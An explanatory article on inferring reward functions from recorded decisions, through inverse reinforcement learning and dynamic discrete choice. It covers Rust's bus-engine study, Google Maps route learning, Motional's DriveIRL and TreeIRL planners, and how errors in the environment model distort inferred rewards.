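# Using inferred reward functions to guide decisions when the environment model is only approximate

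## What is an inferred reward function, and where does a model of the environment enter?

A reward function scores each action in each situation, and the decision-maker is assumed to seek a high total score over time. Usually someone writes the reward function first and then looks for behaviour that scores well. To infer a reward function, an analyst instead starts from a record of decisions that people have already made and works out which scores would explain them. Machine-learning researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and economists call much the same method dynamic discrete choice. In IRL, the person or population whose decisions were recorded is the "expert", however well or badly they decide, and the recorded situations and decisions are the "demonstrations". Analysts have used inferred rewards to recommend driving routes, plan for self-driving cars, study medical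 treatment and predict how people would respond to a change in taxes.

Inferring a reward function from demonstrations also requires an environment model, which describes what each action leads to. The analyst needs this model because people often choose an action for its later effects. In any real system the model is approximate, and its errors can end up in the inferred reward.

### The parts of a decision problem

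A small example from economics has all the parts. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) studied Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher decided whether to keep or replace each bus's engine.

The state, s, is the situation at the moment of choice, which here is the mileage on the engine since the last replacement. The action, a, is "keep" or "replace". The dynamics are the true probabilities p(s′ | s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to the next state s′. If Zurcher keeps the engine, the bus's distance that month is added to the mileage, which restarts from zero if he replaces it. The state must include everything about the past that matters for what comes next. A problem of this form is called a Markov decision process.

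The reward r(s, a) is the score for one month. For Zurcher, it is minus that month's cost, which is the price of an engine if he replaces the old one and otherwise a running cost that rises with mileage. The running cost includes the goodwill the company loses when a bus breaks down with passengers on board. This loss does not appear in any ledger, which is one reason to infer it from decisions. A reward that arrives one month later is worth β times as much as the same reward now, where the discount factor β is a number between 0 and 1. At β = 0, the decision-maker considers only the current month. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

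Two more quantities tie these together. V(s) is the total discounted reward that the decision-maker can expect from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the same total when the first action is a:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summing over the possible next states s′.

The value of an action, Q, is its immediate reward, r, plus the expected discounted value of the state it leads to. That expectation depends on the environment's dynamics, so recovering r from Q depends on them too.

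### Soft-optimal behaviour

A strict maximiser would always take the action with the highest Q. With mileage as the only state variable, Zurcher would then replace every engine above some threshold mileage and none below it. The records rule this out, because he replaced engines at mileages ranging from about 82,000 to 387,000.

Rust's remedy was to suppose that Zurcher knew things the records leave out. A driver might report that a bus was running smoothly, or every bay in the workshop might be full. Each action's value therefore gets an extra random term, which the decision-maker sees and the analyst does not. If these terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve that makes the algebra come out neatly), the probability of each action is

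π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)), summing over all available actions a′.

This is the soft-optimal choice rule. Better actions are more likely, and the odds of choosing the better of two actions rise exponentially with the gap in their values. If the values are equal, each action has a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives the better action a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. People therefore make small mistakes often and large ones rarely. Reward is measured in units of the size of the random term, which the formula sets to 1.

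Taking logarithms turns the rule around:

log [π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′).

The left side is the log-odds of choosing one action over another, which an analyst can estimate by counting how often each is chosen. The right side is the difference between the two actions' long-run values, Q. The counts therefore give differences in Q, but not its level.

The random terms also change what a state is worth, because the decision-maker will see them before choosing and can take advantage of a good one. The value of a state becomes V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), and putting that into the earlier formula gives the soft Bellman equation:

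Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) log Σ exp(Q(s′, a′)).

Although Q appears on both sides, the equation has exactly one solution. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves this by showing that each time any guess at Q is put through the right-hand side, its largest error is multiplied by at most β. Kang also shows that the softening is mild, since the log-sum is never below the largest Q and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions, which is 0.69 for two actions.

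### From recorded choices to a reward

The soft Bellman equation uses a reward and an environment model to compute the probability of each choice. Maximum likelihood works in reverse, searching for the reward that makes the recorded choices most probable. The bus study followed roughly these steps.

1. Write the reward as a formula with a few unknown numbers. One of Rust's preferred versions had two: the cost of a replacement, and the slope of a running cost that rises in a straight line with mileage.
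2. Estimate the environment model from the recorded changes of state. Rust sorted mileage into 90 bins of 5,000 miles and estimated how likely a bus was to move up by no bins, one bin or two in a month.
3. Pick trial values for the unknown numbers and solve the soft Bellman equation with the environment model in place of the true dynamics. The solution gives the probability of replacement at each mileage.
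4. Multiply together the probabilities of the choices that the expert actually made. The product is the likelihood.
5. Adjust the trial values and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the likelihood stops rising.

Rust called this the nested fixed point algorithm because the search must fully solve the decision problem for each trial reward. Evaluating the likelihood once took about four minutes on an IBM PC.

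The estimated cost of a replacement, based on 8,156 monthly observations of 104 buses, was 9.76 units. By Zurcher's own figures, the average replacement cost $8,062, so one unit is worth roughly $826. At that rate, the estimated monthly running cost, including lost goodwill, rises by a little over $2 for every further 5,000 miles.

Those figures assume β = 0.9999, which the analyst supplied. Rust also fitted a short-sighted Zurcher with β = 0, and the slope was about 27 times steeper. This is because a manager who counts future savings will buy an engine to save a little every month for years, whereas one who ignores the future will buy it only if this month's running cost exceeds the engine's price. The far-sighted version fitted the choices modestly better. A later replication, *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, resolved discrepancies in how the data had reached the archives and got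 slightly different estimates, but the results of the tests for short-sightedness were essentially unchanged.

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as miles of motorway or the number of left turns, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) show in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that step 5 adjusts each weight according to the observed total of that feature minus the total predicted under the current reward. If real drivers cover more motorway than the simulated ones, the weight on motorway goes up. At the best fit, the two totals agree. Their algorithm uses the environment model twice in each round, first working backwards to find the action probabilities and then forwards to predict which states the driver will visit.

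### A worked example: treat or wait

Bus engines need a computer. A one-step medical decision needs only arithmetic.

A clinician sees a series of similar patients and either treats or waits. Treatment raises the chance of recovery by 0.3, say from 0.4 to 0.7. The clinician knows this and so does the analyst, so the environment model is correct. Recovery is worth 10, by convention. Treatment also has some burden, c, which covers side effects, expense and trouble, and c is what the analyst wants to find. The outcome follows quickly, so discounting drops out. The two values are

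Q(treat) = 0.7 × 10 − c = 7 − c, and Q(wait) = 0.4 × 10 = 4.

The gap between them is 3 − c. The analyst's records show that the clinician treated 88 of 100 patients. The likelihood is highest when the predicted probability of treatment is also 88%, which corresponds to log-odds of log(0.88 / 0.12), or very nearly 2. Setting 3 − c equal to 2 gives c = 1, so in this clinician's reward function the burden of treating a patient is a tenth of the value of a recovery.

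Only the 2 came from watching the clinician. The 3 is the environment model's 0.3 multiplied by the conventional 10, and the burden c is 3 minus 2. An error in the 0.3 would therefore make c wrong too, even though the fit to the choices stayed perfect. The 10 is a convention because choices alone cannot separate the value of recovery from the burden of treatment.

Using the inferred reward function also requires a model of the environment. Suppose the hospital switches to a weaker drug that raises the chance of recovery by only 0.1. The expected benefit falls to 1, and if the burden is still 1, the gap in value is zero. The soft-optimal rule then predicts that the clinician will treat half the patients. This prediction depends on both the inferred burden and the 0.1, which is a new claim about the environment and may be wrong whether or not the old one was right.

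### Dynamics, beliefs and model

The example used 0.3 for three different things. The first is the true effect of the treatment, which is part of the dynamics and governs how patients recover. The second is the effect the clinician expects and uses to make decisions. The third is the analyst's estimate of the effect, which is part of the environment model and is used in the analyst's calculations. The inference above works if all three are equal, but they may differ.

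Economists usually assume that the expert has "rational expectations", meaning beliefs that match the actual probabilities. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields, call this a strong assumption. The bus study uses one set of estimated probabilities to describe how the buses gained mileage, to represent what Zurcher expected, and to do the analyst's calculations. Rust defended this on the grounds that Zurcher, with more than 20 years in bus maintenance and a job to keep, had both the time and the motive to learn the probabilities. That seems fair for monthly mileage, which Zurcher could watch, but it is harder to accept for events that an expert rarely sees. Even practice does not guarantee accurate beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite work that traces poor serving decisions in professional tennis to distorted beliefs about the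 chance of winning.

Some newer IRL methods are "model-free", meaning that they use the recorded next states directly and never specify p(s′ | s, a). This saves a good deal of computation, but the records then in effect serve as the environment model, so any gaps in them become gaps in the model. Rawat and Rust point out that such methods still implicitly assume rational expectations, and that they give unreliable rewards when recorded transitions are sparse.

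Even if the expert's beliefs were perfect, the analyst's model would differ from the dynamics, most obviously because data are scarce. A full table of transition probabilities for 90 mileage bins and two actions has 16,200 entries, about twice the number of monthly observations Rust had. He reduced the table to two free parameters by assuming that the distance a bus covers in a month does not depend on the wear of its engine.

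The clinic has a worse version of the same problem. Only 12 of the 100 patients went untreated. If the effect of treatment had to be estimated from those records alone, the usual 95% interval around 0.3 would run from about zero to 0.6. The uncertainty grows as the expert behaves more consistently, because a clinician who treats 98 patients in 100 leaves only two who show what happens without treatment. Offline inference can't collect the missing data, because it works from a fixed set of records with no chance to try actions in the real system.

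Unrecorded variables can also cause problems. Rust allowed for hidden information in Zurcher's choices, but he had to assume that it did not directly affect future mileage and carried over from month to month only through mileage, which he conceded was a strong assumption. A worn part that nobody fixes in March, for example, is still worn in April. The problem can be worse in medicine. If a clinician treats the patients who look sickest, and the records do not show how sick they looked, treatment will seem less effective than it is.

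A model's time steps and categories are coarser than the events they represent. In Rust's raw data, a bus that ran far in one month tended to run far in the next, which contradicts his model of mileage. After he sorted the mileage into 5,000-mile bins, this pattern was no longer significant at the 1% level. He attributed the change to information lost in the sorting and used the binned data anyway, which hid the model's error without removing it. Halving the bin size made almost no difference to the estimated replacement cost (9.77 units instead of 9.76), so a coarse model can be good enough for a particular purpose. But that check tested only the bin size, so it doesn't show whether ignoring the month-to-month pattern affects the estimate.

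Systems also change while people are recording them. After the company bought new buses in 1979, it moved older ones to charter work and quieter routes. Rust mainly studied the newer groups of buses, and admitted that treating a bus's use as outside Zurcher's control was "not strictly correct". More records would not have solved this problem, because a longer record includes more changes.

A road map is about as close to an exact environment model as the field gets. Ziebart and colleagues modelled the streets around Pittsburgh as a network of more than 300,000 road segments, in which a left turn always leads to the street on the left. But the model described roads by fixed characteristics, such as speed category and number of lanes, so a driver who avoided a street because of that morning's traffic would look like one who disliked the street.

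### How two fields arrived at the same model

The inverse question is older than either of its names. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked when a given control law, the rule by which a machine adjusts itself, is the best one for some measure of performance. He answered the question for linear systems with quadratic costs, where the engineer has the machine's equations and the environment model is not in doubt. Rust posed his own "inverse" problem in a footnote in 1987, contrasting it with a large literature that derived the best replacement strategy from known costs. He had to estimate his model from data, which introduced most of the difficulties described above.

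Ng and Russell (2000) brought the question into machine learning with *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which characterised all the reward functions under which an observed policy is optimal. This set is inconveniently large and always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, under which any behaviour is optimal. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, Ng and Russell used optimisation to choose, from the rewards that make the expert's policy optimal, one that also scores well on another property, such as separating the expert's policy clearly from the alternatives. Abbeel and Ng (2004) set a more modest goal in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm may never find the expert's reward, but it produces a policy that performs close to the expert's, as measured by that unknown reward.

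Both approaches have trouble with inconsistent experts. Ziebart and colleagues addressed this by assigning probabilities to whole routes, so that routes with equal reward are equally likely and a route's probability rises exponentially with its reward. They fitted the model to GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles. On trips held back for testing, its predicted routes shared 79% of their distance with the routes the drivers took, against 72% for a model that picked the fastest route. The 2008 version only approximated the effect of chance in the environment, which did no harm when modeling road routes. A 2010 successor treated chance properly, and Rawat and Rust observe that this made the machine-learning model nearly identical to the one economists had been using since the 1980s.

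Economics and machine learning still explain the randomness in people's choices differently. In economics, the decision-maker strictly maximises utility, and choices look random because the analyst cannot see everything that went into them. In machine learning, the decision-maker gets a bonus for varying their choices, measured by the entropy of the policy. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own behaviour. Kang proves that, with suitable units, the same reward gives the same policy under both explanations, so data on states, actions and next states cannot distinguish them. The choice of explanation affects how one interprets the reward but not the calculation.

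Economists mostly want to use the inferred reward to predict how people would respond to an untried policy, while IRL researchers want to use it to train a machine to do what the expert does. Both goals require a reward that remains valid outside the conditions in which the behavior was recorded, and an environment model that covers the new conditions. Rawat and Rust warn that an accurate reward does not guarantee good performance if the training relies on a poor model of the environment. They consider building an accurate model from limited data a deep and unresolved problem.

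## Why infer a reward instead of copying the expert's decisions?

Copying an expert's decisions doesn't require a reward function. Behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, trains a model to output the expert's action in each recorded situation. For the clinician in the earlier example, the cloned policy is "treat 88% of these patients", which can be found by counting how many the clinician treated, without knowing what the treatment does.

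The cloned policy fails when the hospital switches to the weaker drug. It still treats 88% of patients because it doesn't account for how well treatment works, whereas combining the inferred reward with the new drug's effect predicts that 50% would be treated. A policy depends on both what the expert wants and how the environment worked at the time. If the inference has gone well, the reward reflects only what the expert wants, so a planner can combine it with a new environment or a new goal.

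### The case for a reward

In route-finding, the right turn at a junction depends on the destination, which changes from request to request. A driver's dislike of tolls or rutted roads changes much less, so the same inferred reward can be used for every destination.

A planner can also replan from wherever a mistake leaves it. A clone has examples only from situations the expert met, so a small error can take it somewhere with few examples, where another error is more likely. Suppose a cloned driver has a 1% chance of taking a wrong turn at each of the 100 junctions on a trip. If it recovers immediately from each error, it makes an average of one wrong turn per trip, but if the first error leaves it lost for the rest of the trip, it is off the route for an average of 37 of the 100 junctions. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that a clone's losses can grow with the square of the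 number of steps. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) weighs this drawback against the fact that cloning takes little computation.

Some evidence for reuse comes from robotics. In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) learned a reward for each of several tasks, such as opening a box, from five demonstrations, and reused it without retraining when the objects, their positions or the camera angle changed. But the learned part of the reward measures progress towards a goal, which a separate success signal defines. They also built the measure from the relative motion of objects so that the camera angle would not affect it. So the experiment shows that a reward can carry over when its designers know in advance what will vary. Mathematically, a reward inferred from behaviour alone is often not guaranteed to carry over to new dynamics.

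### The case for copying

Most IRL algorithms solve a planning problem every time they adjust the reward, and using the learned reward requires planning again. A cloned policy needs no planning at either stage and often no environment model, in which case model errors cannot affect it. If the machine will pursue the expert's goals under the expert's conditions, inferring a reward gains little and lets model errors affect both the reward and the plan based on it.

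Cloning also improves with more recordings, and driving companies have many of them. Researchers can partly reduce its compounding errors by having the expert correct the clone in situations its mistakes lead to, or by disturbing the recorded situations during training so that the clone is trained on examples of recovering.

*TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared both approaches on about 7,000 simulated driving scenarios from Las Vegas. An imitation-trained model caused a collision in about 5% of them, compared with about 1% for planners that use an inferred reward. It scored about the same as those planners on comfort and on closeness to the human driver's path. This fits the usual explanation that an imitation-trained model does well in ordinary traffic and badly in rare cases that its training data barely cover. It's a weak test of imitation in general, though, because the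 model's designers built it to forecast traffic movements and did not train it to cope with the results of its own driving. The comparison also came from Motional, the self-driving company that developed the reward-based planners.

### Google Maps: one reward for every destination

Route recommendation offers the most concrete argument for inferring rewards, because Google had to answer requests between any two points on its map. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* treats the world's roads as a decision problem with about 200 million states. Each state is a road segment, and each action is a turn onto the next one. The dynamics are deterministic, and rewards are not discounted. Every move has a reward of zero or less, which acts as a penalty, and the trip ends at the destination.

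The demonstrations were two weeks of anonymized trips by people using turn-by-turn navigation. The engineers discarded trips that contained loops, had poor GPS data or were unusually long, which left 110 million for training and 10 million for testing. An average car trip covered 9.7 km and about 100 road segments. Because these drivers were shown a suggested route, the reward may partly reflect a habit of following Google's advice.

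The largest version of the reward has 360 million parameters, nearly all of them separate numbers for individual moves from one segment to the next. This is still much smaller than a full table of policies, which would need a number for every pairing of a move with a possible destination, or roughly 360 million times 200 million numbers. A neural network could compress such a table, but Google would still have to run the network at every step of every requested route.

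With a reward, nearly all the computation can be done in advance. Google computes the reward of every move once and stores it in a database. It can also precompute shortcuts through the road network, because the rewards do not depend on the destination. When a request arrives, an ordinary graph search finds the route with the highest total reward. In *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, Google engineer Barnes (2023) credits this arrangement with large savings in cost and waiting time.

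Training was harder. The maximum entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues handles noisy behaviour well but is slow because it considers every possible route to the destination. Older methods compare the driver's route only with the single best one, which makes them faster but less robust to noise. The Google team combined the two approaches in an algorithm called Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP).

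1. Using the current reward, find the best total reward obtainable from each road segment to the trip's destination. Call this v(s). Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the cheapest path through a network, does this quickly.
2. Update the values H times with the soft Bellman equation: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + v(s′), then v(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)). The discount factor and the sum over next states drop out, because each turn leads to one known segment.
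3. Construct a simulated driver who chooses the first H turns at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q), and then follows the single best route to the destination.
4. At each segment of the recorded trip, compare two ways of finishing the journey. In one, the simulated driver takes over immediately. In the other, the real driver's next turn comes first and the simulated driver takes over after it.
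5. Adjust the reward to favour the moves that are more common when the real driver's turn comes first, and to penalise those that are more common when it doesn't. Repeat with other trips.

The horizon H sets how much of the trip RHIP plans with its more compute-intensive method. With no limit on H, RHIP becomes the maximum entropy method, and at H = 0 it becomes one of the older single-route methods. In the team's tests, H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and made training 70% faster than with maximum entropy. The engineers suggest that people may plan this way, weighing nearby alternatives and using only a rough idea of the rest. This is a guess based on how well the model fit the data, since they did not study how drivers plan.

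To make the problem fit in memory, they also divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each. Training the final driving model still took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor.

### How much better were the routes?

The main measure was the share of test trips on which the recommended route matched the driver's route exactly, so a single different turn counted as a miss. For driving worldwide, this share rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, which the team reports as a relative gain of 15.9%. The baseline was the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The average overlap between recommended and actual routes improved less, from 69% to 72%.

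The relative gain for two-wheelers, such as scooters and mopeds, was 24.1%. Two-wheeler data did not exist worldwide, although Barnes calls both gains global. The published two-wheeler results come from nine test cities, including Cairo, Manila and Orlando, where the engineers also compared different forms of reward.

| Scoring rule in the nine test cities | Exact matches, driving | Exact matches, two-wheelers |
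|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| RHIP, weighted sum of road features | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| RHIP, neural network on road features | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| RHIP, separate number for each move | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| RHIP, neural network plus separate numbers | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Choosing RHIP over another IRL method made little difference to how many routes were matched, so its practical advantage is speed. With the same form of reward, the best other method matched 50.1% of driving routes and 55.5% of two-wheeler routes. The p-values for RHIP's lead were 0.051 for driving and 0.122 for two-wheelers. Neither passes the usual 5% test, but the paper calls the lead statistically significant by using a threshold of 0.122, and argues that its test was conservative.

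The form of the reward mattered much more. Adding the separate numbers to the neural network accounts for over half of the driving gain in the nine cities. Those numbers are tied to particular places, such as a junction in Cologne, so they can't help anywhere else.

Even rewards that used only general features, such as road type and surface, lost accuracy when the engineers applied them outside the region they were trained in. The engineers attribute the drop to local preferences, which is plausible, but regions also differ in how well the map describes them. A reward fitted to one region's mapping errors would do worse elsewhere even if drivers everywhere had the same preferences. So the Google results are good evidence that a reward transfers to new destinations, but also evidence against assuming that it will work as well in a new region.

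### The approximations and the Nottingham gate

The environment model behind these rewards was a simplified map. To save memory, the engineers merged any segment with only one exit into the segment after it and added their features together. This doesn't change a reward that is a weighted sum of features, but it introduces an error when the reward is a neural network, because the network's score for the summed features need not equal the sum of its scores for the separate segments. The engineers found that this error had almost no effect. Together with another, lossless form of compression, merging made training 2.7 times faster, and exact matches stayed at about 45%.

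The fixed travel times were harder to dismiss. The model used travel times estimated from past traffic, but drivers reacted to the traffic in front of them. A driver who avoids a jam can then appear to dislike the road, as with the Pittsburgh taxi drivers. If the road jams only at eight each morning, the inferred dislike will be too weak at eight and too strong at noon. The team wanted to use live predictions but said engineering constraints prevented it.

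The best-documented error in the model was in Nottingham, where Google's map marked a short stretch of road as private because of a large gate across it. The routing system therefore penalised the road heavily and sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The gate was almost never closed, and drivers regularly went through. RHIP fitted their behaviour by giving the gated segment a large positive reward. The engineers did not allow total rewards above zero, so this reward was presumably a correction that cancelled most of the private-road penalty.

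The recommended route improved, which is what matters to someone driving through Nottingham. But the number in the reward corrects a false entry in the environment model rather than reflecting a preference for gates. It appears in the reward because training could change only the reward. If someone later fixed the map and left the reward alone, the correction would have no error to cancel, and the road would look better than it is.

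Other examples work the same way. In Spokane, the map showed a route through a row of flexible posts as drivable, and training gave that segment a large negative reward. In Syracuse, the road does close from time to time, so a correction learned while it was open could send someone to a closed road. The engineers found these cases by looking up the largest rewards for individual segments in each area, so at least some of the strongest "preferences" in the model came from mapping errors. They suggest using these rewards to find faults in the map, which seems a better use than studying what drivers like.

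Google had tested its system with real users by 2023, when Barnes reported improvements in live A/B experiments, which give some users the new routes and others the old ones. Barnes's account doesn't include a date for a full launch, and we can't tell from it which reward Google Maps uses in 2026.

### DriveIRL: an inferred reward with limited authority

The Google team considered a simpler design that would use the reward only to rank the five or so routes Maps already suggested. They rejected it because the list often left out the route the driver wanted. Motional, Hyundai's self-driving venture, chose that kind of design for a car. A short list of options that engineers have checked makes good sense when a mistake can injure someone.

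*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner called DriveIRL. The planner receives a detailed map, a route and the positions of nearby road users from other software, and works in three stages.

The first stage uses hand-written code to generate 50 to 150 possible trajectories for the next few seconds. The code combines the planned route with different rates of acceleration, from braking hard at 5 m/s² to accelerating moderately at 1.5 m/s². All the trajectories lead back to the planned lane.

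A safety filter, also written by hand, then checks each trajectory on the list. It assumes that every other vehicle brakes hard, and tests whether the car could follow the trajectory for one second, brake firmly and still stay at least 1.5 metres behind the vehicle ahead. It removes any trajectory that fails.

Only then does the inferred reward come in. A small neural network, with about 88,700 parameters, scores each remaining trajectory on features such as time to collision, distance to the car ahead, jerkiness and compliance with the speed limit. The car follows the trajectory with the highest score. In training, the probability of a trajectory τ is

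P(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / Σ exp(r(τ′)), summing over the proposed trajectories τ′.

This is the soft-optimal rule applied to whole trajectories instead of single actions. Each trajectory already includes its consequences for the next few seconds, so training does not need the Bellman equation. Training still needs an environment model, because time to collision depends on where other road users will be. DriveIRL predicted how other cars would move with a standard car-following formula and assumed that pedestrians would keep walking at the same velocity.

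The reward therefore determined only how briskly the car sped up or slowed down, among options that had passed the filter. It did not determine the route or the lane, and the trained operator in the car took over for construction zones, bus stops and emergency vehicles. The demonstrations came to about 556 hours of driving in Las Vegas, cut into 11-second scenes. The team had removed every scene with a lane change, so the demonstrations matched the reward's narrow role.

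Hand-written safety rules also shaped the learned reward. A human's path rarely coincides with any of the proposals, so training treated the closest proposal that passed these rules as the expert's choice. When proposals that might be unsafe were also allowed, the share of simulated scenes with a collision rose from 0.1% to 3.6%. DriveIRL therefore learned partly from the drivers' preferences and partly from the engineers' idea of which options those drivers could have meant.

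DriveIRL does not avoid the compounding errors of imitation either. Tomov and colleagues randomly shifted the car's starting position, heading and speed during training to teach it to recover from errors. Without this, its safety score in simulation fell from 0.925 to 0.850. They describe the design as a form of classification that inherits some of the safety problems of imitation learning. That seems right, because DriveIRL chooses among a fixed set of plans by their resemblance to what a human did. This makes it closer to copying than the Google system is.

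### What happened on the road

The first road tests were on the Las Vegas Strip. Without the safety filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route. Most interruptions were at places where the operator had to take over anyway, but two were for undesired behaviour. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only where required. The tests showed that the planner could work in heavy traffic, but they were too short to estimate a failure rate reliably.

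Motional's 2025 study covered a much greater driving distance. Tomov and colleagues tested both versions of DriveIRL against a successor, TreeIRL, which replaces the fixed list of accelerations with a tree search. The search tries sequences of speeding up and braking over the next eight seconds, using predictions of where other cars will be. TreeIRL then uses an inferred reward to pick the most human-like of the search's 100 most promising trajectories. They also tested the tree search without the inferred reward.

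| Planner | Miles driven | Miles per safety takeover | Miles per report of jerky driving | Miles per report of driving too slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL without filter | 64.3 | 1.43 | 6.43 | 5.85 |
| DriveIRL with filter | 87.9 | 6.76 | 2.20 | 2.84 |
| Tree search alone | 115.8 | 7.68 | 2.83 | none in 115.8 |
| TreeIRL | 268.4 | 17.89 | 13.42 | 134.2 |

Without its filter, DriveIRL relied almost entirely on the inferred reward and needed a safety takeover about every mile and a half, which is far too often. Adding the filter made takeovers nearly five times rarer, but the ride became jerkier and slower. Tomov and colleagues say this happens because the filter sometimes removes nearly every option on the fixed list, leaving only poor ones to choose from. A better list helped with both problems.

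Comparing the two tree-search rows shows that adding the inferred reward made reports of jerky driving almost five times rarer and more than halved the rate of safety takeovers. The safety effect is less certain because each planner had only about 15 takeovers. If the takeovers were independent, a rough 95% interval for the improvement is 1.1 to 4.8 times. Takeovers also depend on judgement, and the team's simulated replays showed that many would not have ended in a collision. In simulation generally, the four planners' results were much closer together.

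The tree search uses a reward function that engineers wrote by hand, with heavy penalties for collisions and smaller ones for discomfort and for straying from the speed limit. TreeIRL thus uses a handwritten reward to find sensible options and an inferred one to choose among them. The inferred reward did not carry over from DriveIRL, so the team trained it again on 1,360 hours of driving. They tuned the tree search separately beforehand to avoid retraining the scorer for every version. Because the score needs retraining when the list of options changes, it is a less portable statement of preferences than the case for inferring rewards suggests.

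Volkswagen had earlier used an inferred reward in a similar way. *Driving with Style* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) starts with a planner that samples many manoeuvres and scores them with a weighted sum of features. Experts normally set the weights by hand, which is tedious. The team instead learned them from human driving, using a prototype vehicle, and the planner's choices were closer to the human drivers' than with expert-tuned weights. Separate constraints ruled out unsafe manoeuvres, so the reward affected only driving style. The experiments covered static surroundings, with the recognition of other road users switched off, so they provide little evidence about driving in traffic. Rosbach later trained a network to predict a different reward for each driving situation, which fits varied conditions better but gives up a single fixed set of preferences.

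### Driving systems in 2025 and 2026

More recent work also uses inferred rewards to train a policy that then drives without them. *IRL-VLA* (2025) infers a reward model and uses it to train an end-to-end driving policy, a single learned system that handles everything from the camera images to the car's movements. The policy improves by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. Using the reward model avoids the need for a full driving simulator, which takes a lot of computation to run and never exactly matches real driving. The finished policy is fast because it does no planning, but it cannot adapt to a new goal as a planner with a reward can.

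Motional itself has moved towards end-to-end driving. According to Hyundai Motor Group's *Motional’s Las Vegas Robotaxi Pilot*, the company began in 2024 to combine its separate machine-learning models into Large Driving Models, which learn from recordings of real driving. One motive is the cost of expansion, since Motional says every small specialised model needs its own data, testing and repairs in each new city. But the company has not adopted pure imitation. Its chief executive, Laura Major, placed the approach "somewhere in the middle" between specialised models and a single end-to-end one (Tech Brew, 2026). In a technical article, Motional describes a planner with a generator and a ranker, plus reinforcement learning. That layout resembles DriveIRL's, although engineers can train a ranker without inferring a reward.

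Motional began carrying Uber passengers in Las Vegas in driverless cars on 2 December 2026 (Broderick, 2026, *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*). The same cars had joined Uber's app in March with a human operator on board, and the driverless service covers the Strip and downtown but not yet the airport (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026, *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas*). Hyundai's description of the cars does not mention inferred rewards, so the launch is not evidence that they use DriveIRL or TreeIRL.

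## Do inferred rewards make decisions easier to understand?

A planner can use a reward that nobody can read, such as Google's road reward with its 360 million parameters. But many researchers infer rewards to understand an expert or to check what a machine has learned, and they often call the result "interpretable". They use that word for several claims, which need different evidence.

### What "interpretable" can mean

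One argument that rewards make decisions easier to understand is that they are short. Rawat and Rust quote Ng and Russell's view that a reward often gives a "much more parsimonious description of behavior" than a policy does. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives the example of a visitor being driven to the airport by a friend through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can predict where the drive will end without being able to predict any of the turns. The argument is convincing for goals like reaching the airport, but a reward can, like Google's, be much shorter than the policy and still be too long to read.

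People also hope that a reward will show trade-offs as numbers. In the clinic example, the inferred burden of treating a patient was a tenth of the value of a recovery. *Learning "What-If" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Bica, Hüyük and colleagues, 2020) proposes using such numbers to audit medical practice and find where it varies. Treatment rates alone can't do this well, because two hospitals with the same priorities will treat at different rates if their patients differ.

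Outsiders could also compare an expert's stated goals with the goals their decisions reveal. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, tried this on language models told to pursue particular goals. In a typical scenario, someone asks how their cake tasted, and the speaker, who might privately give it one star out of five, picks one of eight phrases. A soft-optimal model of the choice gives separate weights to conveying the truth, being kind, and appearing to strike a certain balance between the two. Telling the language models to be informative or kind shifted these weights in predictable ways, and by more than the same instructions had shifted people's in an earlier experiment. People told to be informative still wanted to look balanced, projecting a mix of 0.49 on a scale from 0 (pure kindness) to 1 (pure information).

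This supports the claim for one-step choices with a few well-chosen goals. Even here, the inference needs an environment model, which describes how a listener would interpret each phrase. Errors in that model would affect the inferred weights.

The last claim is that engineers can find faults in a reward before a machine acts on it. Michaud and colleagues give the example of a reward, learned from human drivers, that favours braking when the dashboard's brake indicator is lit. The reward fits the records, because the indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes, but a car trained on it would probably be unsafe. An engineer who could see that the reward depended on the indicator would catch the fault early. Watching the trained car is slower and less informative, because bad driving could come from either the reward or the training.

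### Forms of reward

How much a reader can check depends on the form the analyst chose.

| Form of reward | What a reader can check | What is hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of a few features | The sign and size of each weight | Anything missing from the list of features |
| Sum of curves, one per feature | Where a feature starts to matter and where its effect levels off | Effects that depend on two features together |
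| Weighted sum of predicted outcomes | Which results of an action the expert seems to care about | Errors in the predictions |
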